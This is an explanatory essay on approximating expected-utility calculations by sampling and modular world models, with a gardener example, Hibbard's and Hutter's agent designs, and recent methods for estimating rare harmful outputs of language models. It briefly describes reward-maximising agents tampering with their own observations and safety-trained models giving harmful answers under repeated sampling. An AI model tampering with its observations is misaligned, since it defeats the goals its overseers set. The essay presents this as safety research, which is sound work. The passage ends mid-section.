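# Approximating expected utility with sampling and modular world models, and what the errors mean for alignment

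## The expected-utility sum and why a bounded agent must approximate it

Expected utility is a score for an action whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, one multiplies each possible outcome's utility, a number for how good the outcome is, by its probability and adds up the products. An agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a person, company or computer program) maximises expected utility when it takes the action with the highest score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order.

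Outside toy problems, no agent can compute the expected-utility sum exactly. An action's outcome depends on what the agent does next, which depends on what it will have observed by then, so the number of possible futures multiplies at every step. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, must therefore estimate the sum.

### The recursion

A gardener has one tomato plant. Her action each evening is to water it or leave it, and her observation each morning is that its leaves are firm or drooping. Her history, *h*, is the ordered list of her actions and observations so far. Her world model, ρ, gives the probability of each possible observation given the history and her next action. Her utility function, *u*, gives every history a number between 0 and 1. Here it adds 0.8 if the leaves are firm that morning and 0.2 if she didn't water the evening before. Her discount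 factor, γ, is a number below 1, here 0.9, by which she multiplies utility for each further day into the future.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book about defining the behaviour of AI systems mathematically before anyone builds them, writes the agent's problem as two equations:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a \in A} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

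Here *A* is the set of actions and *O* the set of observations; *ha* is the history *h* followed by action *a*, and *hao* is *ha* followed by observation *o*. In the first equation, the value of a history is its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the second, the value of an action is the average of *v(hao)* over the possible observations, weighted by the world model's probabilities. Since *hao* is itself a history, the first equation applies to it too, and the two alternate until the last time step. The agent takes the action with the largest *v(ha)*. Hibbard compares this to a chess game in which agent and environment take turns. The procedure is usually called expectimax because it alternates between expectation and maximum.

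Suppose the gardener's world model depends only on how the plant looks this morning:

| Leaves this morning | Action tonight | Chance of firm leaves tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| firm | water | 0.95 |
| firm | leave | 0.75 |
| drooping | water | 0.50 |
| drooping | leave | 0.10 |

The leaves are firm today. If she looks one day ahead, leaving the plant is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.80 and watering it is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so she leaves it. If she looks two days ahead, she must also count the value of her best action on the second evening. That is 0.80 if the leaves are still firm but only 0.40 if they droop, because a drooping plant recovers just half the time even with water. Leaving the plant tonight is then worth 0.80 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 1.43, and watering it is worth 0.76 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 1.46. Including the second day reverses her choice, so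 an agent can't simply save computation by looking only one step ahead.

### What the exact calculation costs

With two actions and two possible observations, a day has four possible continuations, so two days have sixteen possible paths. The number of paths is (actions × observations) raised to the power of the number of steps. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give this as the amount of computation naive expectimax requires and call it unacceptable for all but tiny numbers of steps. An agent with 10 actions, 100 possible observations and 20 steps to plan faces 1,000 continuations per step and 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ paths. A machine that evaluated a billion billion paths a second would need more than 10²⁴ times the present age of the universe to evaluate them all. Even a camera image of ten black-or-white pixels has 1,024 possible values, so 100 observations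 is very few.

Discounting lets the agent stop early, but the number of steps it must consider grows as γ approaches 1. Since utility never exceeds 1, everything more than *n* steps away adds at most a fraction γⁿ of the largest possible total. With γ = 0.9, that fraction falls below one hundredth after 44 steps. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that long-term consequences carry weight. With γ = 0.99, the same precision takes 459 steps, or 10¹³⁷⁷ paths in the example above.

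The agent can avoid evaluating the whole tree in two other ways. If many histories lead to the same situation, it can compute the value of that situation once and reuse it. The gardener can do this because only this morning's leaves matter to her. This works when there are few possible situations, but Hibbard points out that an environment with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, and 300 bits are enough for about 10⁹⁰. The agent can also skip the tree and learn *v(ha)* from experience, as DeepMind's early Atari player did when it learned seven games without using a world model or running the recursion. But it learned an approximation to the value function, so this method still needs an estimate, though of a different kind.

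### AIXI, the ideal agent

So far the gardener has known her probabilities. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn them, and the standard theoretical ideal for that case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in full in 2005. AIXI makes predictions using an idea of Ray Solomonoff's from 1964. It considers every computer program that would have produced the observations so far in response to the actions so far, and weights each program's prediction by 2 to the minus its length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much, so simple explanations dominate. To plan, AIXI runs expectimax over those predictions, with a reward signal from the environment as its utility. Hutter proved it Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. But no computer can run AIXI, however fast, because no program can determine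 in general which other programs will ever halt. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a computer can approach the mixture of programs from below with ever better estimates, but cannot do even this for AIXI itself. Veness and colleagues treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour and approximate both halves, using random sampling for the planning and a much smaller, efficiently computable class of models for the prediction. They describe the result as the first computationally feasible approximation. Researchers still use the ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

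### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard adopts Hutter's idea of learning a world model as a program, but considers only programs with a fixed memory limit. He argues that these are enough because the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits. The programs can also make random choices. Given a history *h*, Hibbard's agent adopts the single program *q* that maximizes P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|), where P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* produces the observations in *h* and |*q*| is the program's length in bits.

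A computer can find this program in finite time. One candidate stores the observations and plays them back. If it is *n* bits long, its score is 2^(−*n*), because it reproduces the history with certainty. Any longer program must score less, however well it predicts the history, so the search can stop at length *n*. Hibbard has made an uncomputable problem computable, but the number of programs up to that length grows exponentially with the length of the history, and he says the procedure isn't practical.

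The utility function brings in a further sum. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, was responding to arguments by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that several kinds of agent, among them those that maximise a reward signal, would choose to tamper with their own observations. (Imagine the gardener painting the leaves green.) His answer was to define utility over the internal states of the learned model, the part that stands for what is really going on, rather than over observations alone. The agent can't see those states directly. It can only weigh the sequences of internal states that fit its history:

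$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Each *z* is one such internal state history, P(*z* | *h*, *q*) is its probability given what the agent has done and seen, and *u_q* is the utility if *z* happened.

In a small example from the 2015 book, a model with two internal states can produce a particular three-step history through two state histories, with probabilities 0.024 and 0.2. Dividing by their total, 0.224, gives weights of about 0.11 and 0.89. If the first state history had utility 1 and the second had utility 0, the utility of the observed history would be about 0.11. This sum has only two terms, but a model with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ states and, over 20 steps, up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ state histories, or roughly 10⁶⁰². The sum over these state histories gives the utility of a single observed history, and the expectimax tree requires such a utility at every node.

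In the full design, the utilities come from simulated people inside the model who rate possible futures, which adds more sums of the same kind. Hibbard first described such an agent in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a conference paper also from 2012. He ended the paper by saying that it would be useful to find computationally feasible implementations. Three years later, in Section 7.7 of the book, he concedes that the equations "cannot be computed exactly using resources available in this universe" and names two remedies.

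The first is Monte Carlo sampling, in which the agent averages over a random sample of the model's state histories instead of summing over all of them. The second is to build the world model out of modules that each cover a few variables and influence one another only through limited channels. In Hibbard's example, an agent simulating a conversation with one person may use a model restricted to communication with that person. Models of individuals can also communicate with each other and with models of animals, other AI systems and inanimate objects.

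In this passage, Hibbard gives no algorithm, no estimate of how many samples are needed, and no rule for deciding where one module ends and the next begins. He also doesn't address the maximum over actions, which sits between the sums and which a plain average doesn't compute. In the following chapter, he replaces the forward recursion with a model that learns to compute values from the agent's past, partly so that the agent can evaluate changes to its own resources. A separate literature on bounded optimality covers how much computing a bounded agent should spend on a decision. Hibbard claims that computation can approximate human values as closely as one likes as computing power and the record of human–AI interaction grow. He gives no rate for this, and whether it is true depends on which error is meant.

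### Three kinds of error

An agent's estimate can be wrong for three different reasons, and what cures one may do nothing for another.

Sampling error comes from drawing finitely many futures. Suppose the gardener's model correctly gives an unwatered plant a 0.75 probability of staying firm, but she simulates twenty mornings instead of doing the sum. The plant is firm in seventeen of them, so she estimates the probability at 0.85 and overrates an evening indoors. With two thousand simulated mornings, her estimate would almost certainly be within 0.05 of the correct figure. Given enough computing, she can make this kind of error as small as she likes.

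Model error is the difference between the world model and the world. Suppose a new wall keeps the rain off the flower bed, and the true chance is now 0.5 while her model still has 0.75. If she simulates a million mornings, her estimate will still converge on 0.75. To correct the model, she needs more observations or a better way of learning from them. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head trying to dry its hair. A good prediction record gives only limited protection against such errors, because the agent's choices determine which predictions matter. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses agents that plan with a learned approximation to an ideal predictor, and notes that training does not constrain predictions for situations that never came up in it, while a planner tends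 to favour the branches where its model is too optimistic.

Utility error is the difference between the utility function the agent uses and what people value. The gardener wants tomatoes, but her utility function counts firm leaves. More samples or better forecasts of the leaves would not help, because even with a perfect model and the exact sum she could raise a lush plant that bears hardly any fruit.

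Hibbard's two remedies introduce different errors from this list. Sampling adds sampling error, which the agent can reduce by drawing more samples. Splitting the model into modules adds model error wherever the split removes a real influence between them. For example, an agent that simulates each member of a family separately will miss what they would have persuaded each other to do, however many simulations it runs.

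The categories also overlap in his design. Because the agent computes utility from the internal states of its learned model, a mistake about the world can become a mistake about what is good. Hibbard acknowledges this and adds that even without gross errors, the utility function only approximates what the designers intended, because the agent learns its model from a limited history with limited computing resources. The agent is therefore supposed to recompute both the model and the utility function as its history and resources grow.

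## Estimating an average over futures by random sampling

Hibbard's first remedy, random sampling, is easiest to analyse for an agent with a fixed policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each history. Suppose the gardener's policy is to water the plant on evenings when its leaves droop and to leave it alone when they are firm. Because her policy determines every action, the recursion no longer includes a maximum over actions, only an average over possible mornings. An agent that chooses afresh each evening needs tree search, which the next section covers.

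### The Monte Carlo estimate

To estimate that average, the gardener simulates futures in her world model. She applies her policy to tonight's leaves, draws tomorrow's leaves at random with the probability the model gives them, applies the policy to the result, draws again, and carries on to the last day she cares about. Along the way she adds up the discounted utility, which leaves her with one number, *G*, for the whole future. After *n* independent simulations, her Monte Carlo estimate of the policy's value *V* is the mean of the *n* numbers:

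$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i$$

Over two days, starting from firm leaves, her policy can lead to four futures:

| Leaves tomorrow | Leaves the day after | Probability | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| firm | firm | 0.5625 | 1.90 |
| firm | drooping | 0.1875 | 1.18 |
| drooping | firm | 0.1250 | 0.92 |
| drooping | drooping | 0.1250 | 0.20 |

Multiplying each *G* by its probability and adding the results gives *V* = 1.43, the same value the exact recursion gave for leaving the plant tonight. Her simulations produce each future with the same probability it has in that sum, so the expected value of one simulated *G* is 1.43, and so is the expected value of an average of any number of them. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, which means only that overestimates and underestimates balance out over many repetitions. A single simulation never returns 1.43, and more than half the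 time it returns 1.90.

How far a typical estimate lies from *V* depends on the spread of *G*. Its standard deviation, σ, is about 0.60 here. The variance of a sum of *n* independent draws is *n*σ², and dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 simulations the gardener's standard error is 0.06, and with 10,000 it is 0.006. Each additional decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many simulations. Watering tonight and then following the same policy is worth 1.46, only 0.03 more than leaving the plant, and she would need about 2,000 simulations of each plan to reduce the standard error of the difference to half that gap. She should calculate the average exactly instead, since there are only four futures to add up.

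Sampling helps when the exact sum is infeasible because the number of possible futures does not appear in the formula. The agent from the last section, with 10 actions, 100 possible observations and 20 steps to plan, has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible futures even after a policy has fixed its actions. Simulating one future takes 20 random draws, so simulating 10,000 takes 200,000 draws. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

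### How many samples are enough

An agent usually doesn't know σ in advance. Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that needs only the range of the quantity. If *G* always lies between 0 and 1, then

$$P\left(|\hat V_n - V| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof uses an arbitrary positive number *s*. The chance that the estimate exceeds *V* by at least ε is at most the expected value of exp[*sn*(V̂ₙ − *V* − ε)], because that exponential is at least 1 whenever the excess occurs and is never negative. Since the simulations are independent, this expected value is a product of *n* factors, one per simulation. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(*s*²/8 − *s*ε) when the simulated quantity lies in an interval of length 1. The resulting bound on the product is smallest when *s* = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2*n*ε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, and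 adding the two gives the factor of 2 in front.

For 95% confidence, the agent sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for *n*, which gives *n* = ln(40)/(2ε²). Keeping the error to at most 0.1 then takes about 185 samples, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes about 18,450. Making the error bound ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many samples, while cutting the chance of exceeding the bound from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million takes only about four times as many.

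These errors are fractions of the range of *G*. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a utility of up to 1 at every step, the total for a long future can reach 100, so the 18,450 samples estimate the average total to within 1. That may be precise enough if the policies being compared differ by 10, but it's useless if most of the range comes from very rare outcomes.

### A rare disaster

Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000 and otherwise causes no loss. Its expected loss is 10. If the agent samples 10,000 futures, the chance that none of them contains the disaster is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%, and the estimate is then 0. About 9% of the time the disaster appears once and the estimate is 100, ten times too high. The estimate is unbiased because the occasional large overestimates balance the usual zeros, but any single estimate is either 0 or at least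 100.

The agent can't detect the problem from its own sample. When all 10,000 sampled futures show a loss of 0, the standard error computed from them is also 0. The true σ is about 3,160, so the true standard error is about 32, and reducing it to 1 would take 10 million samples. Hoeffding's bound is still correct here but no longer informative. It guarantees that 18,450 samples give an estimate within 10,000 of the truth, and an estimate of 0 meets that guarantee. Guaranteeing an estimate within 1 would take about 1.8 trillion samples.

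Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, use cases like this to argue that people can't be making decisions by plain sampling. They score a game of Russian roulette as a gain of 1 for the thrill, with probability 5/6, and a loss of a billion for death, with probability 1/6. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 of them to decline the game 99.99% of the time. For a one-in-a-million risk of the same loss, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, that person would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the crash at least once. With any realistic number of imagined rides, they would almost always take the risk, although its expected value is about −1,000.

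### Importance sampling

Plain sampling wastes nearly all its effort on futures in which nothing happens. Importance sampling draws the important futures more often than they would occur and then corrects for having done so. If *p* is the true distribution of futures, *f* the quantity to average and *q* any other distribution that can produce every future that matters, then

$$\sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

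The agent therefore draws futures from *q*, multiplies each result by the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and takes the mean.

In the disaster example, suppose *q* produces the disaster half the time. The disaster's weight is then 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so each time it comes up it adds 1,000,000 × 0.00002 = 20. An uneventful future has a loss of 0, so it adds 0 whatever its weight. Each draw therefore adds 20 or 0 with equal probability. The mean and standard deviation are both 10, so 100 draws give a standard error of 1. Plain sampling needed 10 million draws to reach the same standard error.

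Drawing the disaster every time would be better still, since every draw would return exactly 10. In general, for a quantity that is never negative, the best *q* draws each future with probability proportional to *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*), and a single draw from it gives the exact answer. But to turn those products into probabilities, the agent must divide them by their sum, which is the expected value it is trying to estimate.

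So the agent has to know roughly which futures contain the large losses. Suppose it hasn't thought of a second disaster, as rare and as harmful as the first, which brings the true expected loss to 20. Half the agent's draws go to the disaster it knows about and the other half follow the ordinary probabilities, so 100 draws miss the unknown one 99.95% of the time. The agent then reports a loss of 10, half the true figure, with a standard error of only 1, which makes the estimate look reliable.

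Reweighting also helps estimate Hibbard's average over internal state histories. In his small example, the observed history has a probability of 0.224. If the agent ran the model freely and kept only the runs that matched its observations, it would discard 78% of them. After a hundred observations that each had a probability of 1/2, only about one run in 10³⁰ would match. Instead, the agent can force each run to follow the real observations and weight it by their probability under the model. Over a long history, a few runs end up with almost all the weight, so practitioners periodically copy the runs with high weights and drop those with low weights, a method called particle filtering.

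### Sampling outcomes by how much they matter

Lieder and colleagues propose that people solve the roulette problem with a form of importance sampling, which they call utility-weighted sampling. They start from the fact that the squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. As the number of imagined outcomes *s* grows, the squared bias of their estimate falls as 1/*s*² and the variance only as 1/*s*, so they look for the distribution that minimises the variance. It is

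$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\bigl|\Delta u(o) - E[\Delta u]\bigr|$$

where Δ*u*(*o*) is the utility gained or lost if outcome *o* follows from the action. An outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far it departs from what the person expects. This formula again contains the expected value that the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues replace it with the average from similar past decisions, or with zero when there is nothing to go on.

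With zero in that place, the person only has to count whether good or bad outcomes came to mind more often, because the sampling already accounts for the size of each outcome. For example, a person might choose between a sure $1 and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. Compared with the sure dollar, the gamble gains $98 one time in ten and loses $2 nine times in ten. Multiplying the size of each difference by its probability gives 9.8 and 1.8, so the win comes to mind about 84% of the time. Someone who imagines the outcome twice and breaks ties at random therefore makes the better choice, the gamble, about 84% of the time. Two outcomes drawn at their true frequencies would include a win only 19% of the time.

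In Russian roulette, the first outcome that comes to mind is death more than 99.99% of the time, so one sample is about as likely to include death as 51 samples drawn at the true probabilities. But the estimate from that one sample is minus a billion, about six times worse than the true value, because Lieder and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights, which introduces a bias when there are few samples. They accept this because the decision is still right. However, their derivation justifies ignoring the bias only when *s*, the number of samples, is large, and they apply the result to a person who imagines one or two outcomes. If a computer used such an estimate in a further calculation, rather than to decide yes or no, the sixfold error would carry over into that calculation.

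The method also needs a way to produce extreme outcomes before working through them. Lieder and colleagues suggest that in people, memory does this, because a shocking event leaves a stronger trace than an ordinary one. They tested a prediction of this idea by asking 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015. After excluding 22 who failed attention checks, they compared the answers for 37 events with official statistics. The more extreme participants judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving house by half. This fits the theory, but news coverage could produce the same pattern. Lieder and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also overestimated events more when those events received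 more coverage.

In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, however, people who learned the odds from experience chose as if rare events happened less often than they did. The effect was weaker when the rare event was also extreme, but rarity mattered considerably more than extremity. One explanation in the paper is that people rely on small samples that often miss the rare event, which is also how plain sampling fails. By contrast, participants in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* drew too many rare outcomes from lopsided distributions, which distorted the averages they experienced. People probably do give extreme events extra attention, but not reliably enough to avoid every form of the roulette problem.

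### Heavy tails and unbounded utilities

In the disaster example, no loss could exceed 1,000,000. Suppose instead that losses have no upper limit, and that the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *x*^(−1.1) for every *x* above 1. The chance is then about 8% for a loss above 10 and about 0.05% for a loss above 1,000. Deaths in wars follow a curve of roughly this shape, though not necessarily with this exponent. The expected loss is 11, but the variance is infinite, so σ/√*n* is infinite for every *n* and can't be used to estimate the sampling error.

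The sample average still approaches 11, but very slowly. Its typical error shrinks as *n*^(−1/11), so the agent needs a hundred billion times as many draws to make the error ten times smaller. In 10,000 draws, the largest loss is typically around 4,300, and losses above that size account for 43% of the expected value. Most sets of 10,000 draws contain few or no losses that large, so the estimate usually falls well short of 11. With a million draws, losses above the typical largest one still account for 28% of the expected value.

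An agent that knew the exact curve could use importance sampling or calculate the mean directly. But it would have to learn the exponent from data, which would replace the sampling error with a model error. The expected loss is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent is 1.2 rather than 1.1, the expected loss is 6 rather than 11, and if it is 1.05, the expected loss is 21.

At an exponent of 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. The best-known example of an infinite expectation is the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the sum is infinite. A simulated average is always finite, but it tends to rise as more games are played. It is typically around 10 after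 a thousand games and around 20 after a million, so an agent's estimate would mainly reflect how many games it had simulated.

If utility is unbounded, no number of samples can by itself guarantee an accurate estimate. For any *n* the agent chooses, there could be an outcome with probability 1/(100*n*) that *n* samples would miss about 99% of the time and that is bad enough to reverse any conclusion.

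Hibbard's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which rules this out. An outcome that the sample misses can then change the expected utility at a single step by no more than its probability. But bounding the scale doesn't make the rare disaster easier to handle. If an agent fits a loss of 1,000,000 into a scale from 0 to 1, an everyday loss of 1 becomes a millionth of the range, and detecting it under Hoeffding's bound takes the same 1.8 trillion samples. The agent could shrink disasters on the scale so that everyday stakes showed up, but it would then be estimating a different utility function, in which disasters have less weight. That is a utility error if people think the disaster is a million times worse.

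### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI systems. The probability that a language model does something catastrophic is also an expected value, the average of a number that is 1 when the harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't. A developer tests thousands of queries before release, and the public then sends billions. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would probably not appear in the tests but would occur about once a day in a system that answers a million queries daily.

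Wu and Hilton (2024), both at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this into a test with known answers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task was to estimate how often a language model would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of input text. They found the true frequencies by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would usually return 0.

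Two of the methods use importance sampling. They steer the random inputs towards text that makes the target more likely, then reweight the results. A third method doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A fourth, simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

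Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton were still more hopeful about the methods that extrapolate from activations, because importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour. That is no easier than the search for bad inputs that developers already do in adversarial training, and an estimate is most needed when nobody can find such an input.

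Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in that comparison. Wu and Hilton used an error measure that is infinite for an estimate of 0, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu devised a measure that stays finite at 0. They report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, and that the activation method's independence assumption tends to make its estimates too high.

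Their own method uses multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If an event has a chance of 1 in 100,000, the method might find five thresholds such that a case that has passed one has a chance of 1 in 10 of passing the next:

$$P(\text{event}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_5 \mid L_4) = 0.1^5$$

The algorithm starts with many random cases, discards those below the first threshold, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. It repeats this with higher thresholds until it reaches the event, then multiplies the fractions kept at each step. Parulekar and Liu apply it to a fitted distribution of activations, so any mismatch between that distribution and the real one also affects the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, their method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models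 and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could win because it tends to overestimate, and an overestimate may well be better for someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures.

Large models bring in a further source of chance, because they usually choose their words at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them into complying. They first took the single response that each model produces when it always picks the likeliest next word, and then 10,000 random responses to every request. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response:

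| Model | Single response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid generating 10,000 responses every time, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that was more likely to comply, and reweighted the responses by how likely the original model was to give them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. This saving is useful but far smaller than the factor of 100,000 in the made-up disaster, where the agent knew exactly which future to draw. Comparing against 10,000 ordinary samples also can't show whether an estimate well below 1 in 10,000 is right. Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording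 of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

Extrapolation can be used to estimate the risk from queries that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assigned each query a probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour and estimated the largest *p* among many more queries than they had tested. They converted *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), because extreme-value theory suggests that, for high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it.

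In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. Their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, against 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one did so 72% of the time. A developer could use these forecasts as a warning, but they are too rough to certify that a model is safe. A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that real users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people trying to break a model have a strong incentive to send queries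 that don't.

Several groups published further methods in 2026. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts computation towards promising responses while the model is still writing them, and describes the field as being at an early stage. Methods of this kind need a score for how promising an unfinished response is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers one natural choice, the probability that the event will eventually occur given the text so far. But before the first word, that score is the probability of the event itself, so anyone who could compute it would already have the answer, as with the perfect *q* in importance sampling.

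### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure, without drawing samples. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and suppose we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately would take at least 3 million, enough to see each condition about once. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only because the conditions are independent. If all three usually had the same cause, the true chance could be close to one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of up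 to a trillion.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that for any network there is a short explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm do at least as well as sampling. In its first version, the algorithm may take as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its estimate *Ĝ* of the average output *E*[*M*] must satisfy

$$(\hat G - E[M])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(M)$$

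This is the squared standard error from earlier with *n* = 1/ε². ARC amended it because an "explanation" could simply state the answer. The revised version requires the algorithm to answer a family of questions about the network, and the error is averaged over a random choice of question.

For networks in general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. If the output depends on ten yes-or-no inputs in an essentially random way, an algorithm has to check all 1,024 combinations, and a random sample of them does almost as well. ARC expects to do much better on trained networks, which it believes are highly structured. No one has proved the principle, and ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", its term for estimates that come from structure.

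The most complete result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of successive layers of units, with random connection strengths and inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Its algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants. The first are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

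For a network *w* units wide with a fixed number of layers, plain sampling takes time proportional to *w*²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only *w*/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to be small relative to 1/*w*. They also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a common activation function that the proof doesn't cover. The algorithm beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

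The advantage was larger for rare events. *N* samples give almost no information about a probability far below 1/*N*. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its algorithm sometimes came within 30% of probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*, using about as much arithmetic as sampling. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made little effort to optimise the code for their hardware.

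The method relies on the network being random, but the networks people use are trained. It assumes that each layer's activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest departures from it, whereas training can make more complicated departures important. ARC thinks its algorithm will need some form of advice, updated throughout training, about which departures to track, and expects this step to be much harder than the one it has completed.

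Ordinary training also works by sampling, so it does nothing to prevent a dangerous event that never appears in the training data. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to address this by estimating how often a model will cause catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure, because otherwise training would tend to produce a model whose catastrophes the estimator misses.

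## Sampling futures in which the agent will choose again

An agent that will choose again after each observation can't find an action's value by averaging whole random futures, because simulating each future requires filling in later actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet.

Suppose a neighbour offers the gardener a cold frame, a glass box that protects the plant if she opens it on warm mornings and keeps it shut on cold ones. Half of all mornings are warm. Handling the frame correctly is worth 1, handling it wrongly is worth 0, and doing without it is worth 0.7. She will see the weather before she touches the frame, so having it is worth 1. But if she simulates mornings in which she opens or shuts it at random, her average approaches 0.5, and always opening it or always shutting it gives the same average. She would then wrongly decline the offer, and running a million simulations would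 only make her more confident.

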